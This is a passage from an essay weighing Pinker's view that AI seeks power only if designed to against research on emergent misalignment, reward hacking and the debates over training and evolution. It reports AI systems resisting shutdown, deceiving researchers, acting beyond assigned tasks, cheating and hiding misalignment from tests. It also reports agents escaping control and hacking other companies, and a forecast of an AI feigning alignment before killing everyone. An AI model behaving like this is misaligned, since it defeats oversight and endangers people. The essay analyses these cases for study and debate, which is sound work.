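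Wang and colleagues' headline figures don't show how much of this misalignment is about power, because they don't count a bare wish for more power as misaligned unless it is malicious or illegal. Some of their test questions also prompt answers about power, for instance by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Vetter and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful advice, after which between 17% and 35% of the answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then amplified individual features in models without this training. Most of the features that caused misalignment concerned pursuing power and control. Amplifying one led a model to declare, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". In a collection of a million web pages, the pages that activated such features most strongly were often about villains, domination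 and coercion.

Vetter and colleagues chose which features to test partly because they looked harmful or manipulative, so villainy among the results is not very surprising. They also can't show that the models learned the features from pages like these. Fine-tuning models on the human-written pages themselves made them incoherent more than malicious. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another AI model wrote from the same material produced up to 10.83% misaligned answers. Training on text about villains evidently isn't enough, and the form of the text matters. The standard test has only eight questions and uses an AI model as judge, and its critics call it unrealistic. It also records what a chatbot says rather than any attempt to take power.

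*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. In one mid-sized model, blocking a set of persona-related patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding those patterns without any fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the prevention less impressive. Nadaf leaves open where the patterns came from.

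### When models learn to cheat

A defender of Pinker could reply that engineers put the malice into a model when they trained it on bad advice. That reply is weaker for reward hacking, in which a system learns on its own to score highly without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, linked such cheating to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same link. Misalignment rose as models began to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect. Their cheating models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main test of misalignment.

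Anthropic has used a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which engineers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model may still cheat, but cheating with permission is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, so learning to do it need not lead the model to adopt other bad traits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, this kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. Teaching a model the same lesson through specially written documents did not protect it, even though the model affirmed the lesson when questioned and defended it in debate.

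Training on ordinary good examples can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. If the model had a hidden wish for power and so little training removed it, the wish can't have been very deep.

Misalignment may remain even when standard tests no longer detect it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, a model whose training mixture had contained only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.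 Neither later training on 10,000 good examples nor inoculation prompting removed this weakness. After inoculation prompting, instructions that merely resembled the original one could bring the misbehaviour back, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, though still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their models. Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies are worth using, provided that developers don't take a clean test result as proof that the misalignment is gone.

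### Goals, roles and misunderstandings

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several leading models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour.

Bad behaviour that comes from a misunderstanding should stop when the instructions become clear. If a model is playing a role picked up from human text, the behaviour should come and go with cues for that role. A stable goal should persist through changes of wording and setting. By this standard, the CoinRun network had something like a very simple stable goal, since it headed right in level after level. Emergent misalignment looks more like a role. It depends on cues, it involves features that respond to fictional characters, and permission to cheat can largely prevent it.

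A role that a language model plays can still be evidence against Pinker's claim. If the model picks up a taste for dominance from human writing, the motive came from natural selection acting on the writers, and no engineer had to intend it. Such a model fits neither side of his contrast between evolved minds and designed machines. It also wouldn't have to be a mesa-optimizer. If a model with access to a company's money and computers slips into the part of a power-hungry character, it may do what that character would do, whether or not it has a lasting goal of its own.

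A model can represent a motive without having it, but in the fine-tuning experiments the models began to answer like villains without being asked to. This is much stronger evidence about what models say than about what they would do with real power. It also doesn't contradict Pinker's weak claim, since GPT-4o did not behave this way before that fine-tuning. But "only if we program it in" is no longer a good description of how a machine could acquire such a motive.

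### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

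OpenAI presumably did not design a model to deceive its own staff, so the case is evidence against at least the strong claim's assumption that a machine's bad behaviour has to come from its design. It doesn't show that the model wanted power, because a system may lie or overstep just to get a task done, and the news reports don't establish why this one did.

Pinker was also partly right. He told Russell that engineers would test a system thoroughly before giving it control of anything, and that nobody would buy a phone that disobeyed its owner. OpenAI tested its model, found that it disobeyed, and didn't sell it. But testing is a safeguard only if the bad behaviour appears during the tests, and Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard questions almost every time.

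## The dispute over comparing training with evolution, 2022 to 2026

In 2014, MIRI answered Pinker with the example of a machine told to calculate digits of pi. A decade later, its researchers were more worried about goals nobody had assigned. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk first published on MIRI's website, argues that a superhuman AI would very likely pursue goals, and that they would very likely be the wrong ones.

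Two of its coauthors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say there will be no simple relationship between what AI executives think they are ordering, what training rewards and what the machine ends up wanting. They compare this with natural selection. Knowing that selection favours reproduction wouldn't have helped anyone predict that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge tails.

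Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument close to the one Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, but much less cautiously. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Whether or not they had Pinker in mind, their argument contradicts his view that a machine would be dangerous only if somebody gave it dangerous goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an analogy for training. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will literally undergo natural selection as companies compete. The two claims are independent and have drawn different objections.

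### Is training like natural selection?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing on behalf of their AI company, Mechanize. They write that the company's critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They accept that evolution and gradient descent both repeatedly adjust something to improve a score. But they put much more weight than Hubinger and colleagues did on the fact that natural selection acts only through the genome. The genome holds far less information than a brain, and nothing that an animal learns during its life.

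Some critics of the comparison liken evolution to training a procedure that then trains a network. Odd habits in that network would not be surprising, even if nobody could predict them from the score used to train the procedure. But they argue that this is little evidence about a network that engineers train directly, on data and a score they know.

Barnett and colleagues argue that training is better compared with the way a brain learns than with evolution, because learning also changes the connections that produce behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

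This makes the human case a poor basis for predicting how often training will go wrong, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. Gradient descent directly adjusted every setting of the CoinRun network, which still learned to run past the coin. Finer control helps only once engineers have a situation in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

The upbringing example has a similar limitation. Children absorb their parents' morals, but they also have many traits of their own, including whatever makes them compete with their siblings. Upbringing also shapes behavior most reliably in familiar surroundings. It is harder to predict how a person from a modest home will behave after gaining absolute power, and that case is closer to what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

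One can also question whether humans missed evolution's target. Gradient descent adjusts a model to reduce an error that an engineer defined, but nothing in nature calculates an organism's fitness and adjusts the organism accordingly. Fitness measures how well some variants survived and reproduced compared with others. Selection favoured particular traits in particular places, such as a taste for sugar among foragers, and a person who likes sugar today has that trait. So the human case might even suggest that processes like evolution and training reliably produce what they reward.

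This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that evolution "wanted" people to maximise their offspring and failed. But the red-door maze could be described the same way. Training favoured going to red things in mazes with red doors, and the network goes to red things. Unlike evolution, though, the engineers wanted a particular result, and they didn't get it. The mismatch that matters is between the machine's goal and what its makers intended, and it would exist even if evolution had no target.

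### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They ask for predictions about existing AI systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and say that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people talk to AI systems every day, in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

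Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because companies train it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce that behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

The value of a clean record as evidence depends on how a system with a hidden goal would behave. Suppose it would reveal the goal in one conversation in a thousand, independently each time. Its chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without revealing it would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a hidden goal. But if the system would always conceal the goal until it was strong enough to win, its record would be clean until then, and that would be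 no evidence against a hidden goal. Barnett and colleagues are right to be suspicious of a theory that is always defended by assuming the second case. However, their cookie example relies on knowing a lot about colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people.

The more modest theory of 2019 does make predictions about existing systems, and the CoinRun experiment bore one of them out. The further claim that such goals will be lethal in a superhuman system remains hard to test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay defends relying on logic here, since some dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter also complains that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour early, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. The difficulty of testing is real,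 but it also means that confidence like Yudkowsky and Soares's has to rest on argument alone.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery of users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect such behaviour from alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that all of it is recognisably human, since Hitler was a real person and people cheat and flatter too. They think a "human drives" theory fits the evidence better.

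They seem to be right about that, and it fits the fine-tuning experiments in which models took on the role of a villain. But it weakens Pinker's argument that a machine would lack human drives because it hadn't evolved. If AI systems pick up human drives in training, some of them may pick up the desire for power. Barnett and colleagues add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept machines that are morally similar. Another commenter on their essay argues instead that a single superintelligent human would also be a serious danger, probably out of ordinary selfishness.

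In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticises the book on different grounds, arguing that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". The red-seeking maze-runner, for instance, causes no trouble in any building with red doors. It is harder to ensure safe behaviour on the inputs that matter most, such as a real chance to seize control, because engineers can't safely test the AI on those beforehand.

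Barnett and colleagues think engineers can approach such situations gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people get only one try, because methods that work on a weak AI must also work, the first time, on one that could kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two levels of ability. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and AI systems will presumably spend time at that level too, while people watch and correct them. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. This is the same argument for testing that Pinker makes, with better examples. It works for faults that people can detect while the system is still weak enough to correct.

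A year after the book, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) pointed to events of that intermediate kind in an anniversary post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. The post cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

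The agents' behavior was far from a plot to kill everyone, but it is the sort of thing Omohundro predicted in 2008. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would break out and hack other firms. The behavior doesn't settle whether the underlying drives are alien, because the agents also chose leaders, put pressure on one another and sometimes sacrificed themselves, which sounds rather human. People did notice, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, although OpenAI's first public account came only at the end of July and understated what had happened.

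### Could AI systems undergo natural selection themselves?

Pinker's argument relies on engineered systems not having gone through a competition. Hendrycks says they will. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument in order to dispute it. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
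3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences that matter.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He expects competition to push companies and governments to hand over decisions to the most effective agents, and expects these agents to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints". Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he thinks it will produce selfish machines too.

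Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers who thank Pinker among others for discussing their paper with them, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, where both count as selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that definition but say the distinction is decisive for predictions about selfishness, because a breeder can select against that trait. Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, but his definition also covers selection by breeders.

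They therefore propose domestication as the better comparison. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because companies borrow freely from one another's work and can redesign a system from scratch, which leaves few separate lineages in which small inherited changes could accumulate.

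Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. But they deny that selfishness emerges by default. This is very nearly Pinker's claim, with selection by people in place of design.

Hendrycks's best answer is that companies select for agents that win customers and beat competitors as well as for gentleness, and may reward ruthlessness without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich reply that markets can reward safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer. Hendrycks grants that competition sometimes has this effect. It did in these cases because passengers, regulators and courts punished visible failures. An agent that quietly misleads its owner's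 competitors might not be punished, and its owner may be pleased with the results.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses, and that, unlike them, it is opaque to its own engineers. But they don't think opacity makes selection blind, since breeders bred selectively for thousands of years without knowing what genes were.

The history of breeding seems to me less comforting than Boudry and Friederich suggest. In one of their own examples, new varieties of potato have often turned out to be poisonous because breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They also quote Darwin, who wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A selector can have a clear purpose and still be unable to see the trait that matters. A breeder who selects for large potatoes also gets whatever comes with size, just as an engineer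 who selects for good behaviour gets whatever goal is behind it.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands what people are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They object that this is close to circular, since a machine that schemes to protect its selfishness must already be selfish. But deceptive alignment doesn't require selfishness, because even a system that wanted only red objects would have a reason to hide that goal from its engineers. Boudry and Friederich allow that this sort of deception could be catastrophic, but they set it aside because it wouldn't be Darwinian. They also set aside instrumental goals. Their paper is therefore a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't defend Pinker's strong claim against his other critics.

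Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They expect AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, to evolve a drive for dominance and resist being switched off. The agents that escaped in 2026 met some of these conditions, but selection would also need many generations of copies that inherit their differences.

### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

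ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* excerpts an undated passage in which Pinker repeats his older argument, blaming stories of AI takeover on "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power".

Pinker's public disagreement with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander began with a different subject, the language model GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces their 2022 debate about the model to a series of emails. Pinker was more impressed by its blunders, and Alexander and Aaronson by its abilities.

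On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Six days later, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), partly because such debates "engage the psychology of dominance". He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maker. But people chose the goal in the paperclip scenario, so someone could find that scenario preposterous and still worry about goals that come from training.

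Alexander had also accused Pinker of telling the public that people fear AI only because they are male, which recalls Pinker's 2015 remark about "alpha-male psychology". Pinker answered that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That is true, but his 2015 remark was about the people who held the idea.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 to four arguments from Pinker's letter. Pinker first argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow into omniscience. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He reminds Pinker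 that Pinker doubted in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially", when it couldn't yet work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. By the time of the letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander clearly makes the stronger case in this exchange, but it is about what AI can do, not what it would want. The two are connected in Russell's example of the coffee robot, which would benefit from attacking people only if they were unlikely to stop it. If Pinker were right about the limits of intelligence, a machine with a bad goal might never be able to act on it. He would then have a reason not to worry that didn't depend on where the machine's goals came from.

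Robbins (2026) credits Alexander with the view that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a short satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. That would be the reply from learned goals, or close to it, made directly to Pinker. Robbins mentions no answer from Pinker on this point. Because the piece is satire, it is weak evidence of what either man wrote and even weaker evidence of what either left out.

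Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", helps cure most diseases and end poverty, and then kills everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

Pinker's old argument doesn't work against this scenario. The AI has no evident love of power, and it kills people because they are in its way. Its makers evidently didn't intend the goal it is pursuing, and its long wait is an example of deceptive alignment. To rebut the scenario, Pinker would have to show that training is unlikely to produce such a goal, that people would detect it, or that the AI couldn't carry out its plan. According to Robbins, he makes an argument of the last kind, that AI's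 reliance on human-made chips and electricity protects people. She reports that Alexander's answer is that people will hand over the power themselves.

Four days later Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast. In the episode notes, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker has argued since 2014 that it doesn't, and his critics mostly agree. The critics ask whether training could produce such a desire, or some other goal that power would serve. Neither the notes nor the openings of Pinker's letter and essay mention training as a source of goals, and they don't establish whether he now has an answer to the critics' question.
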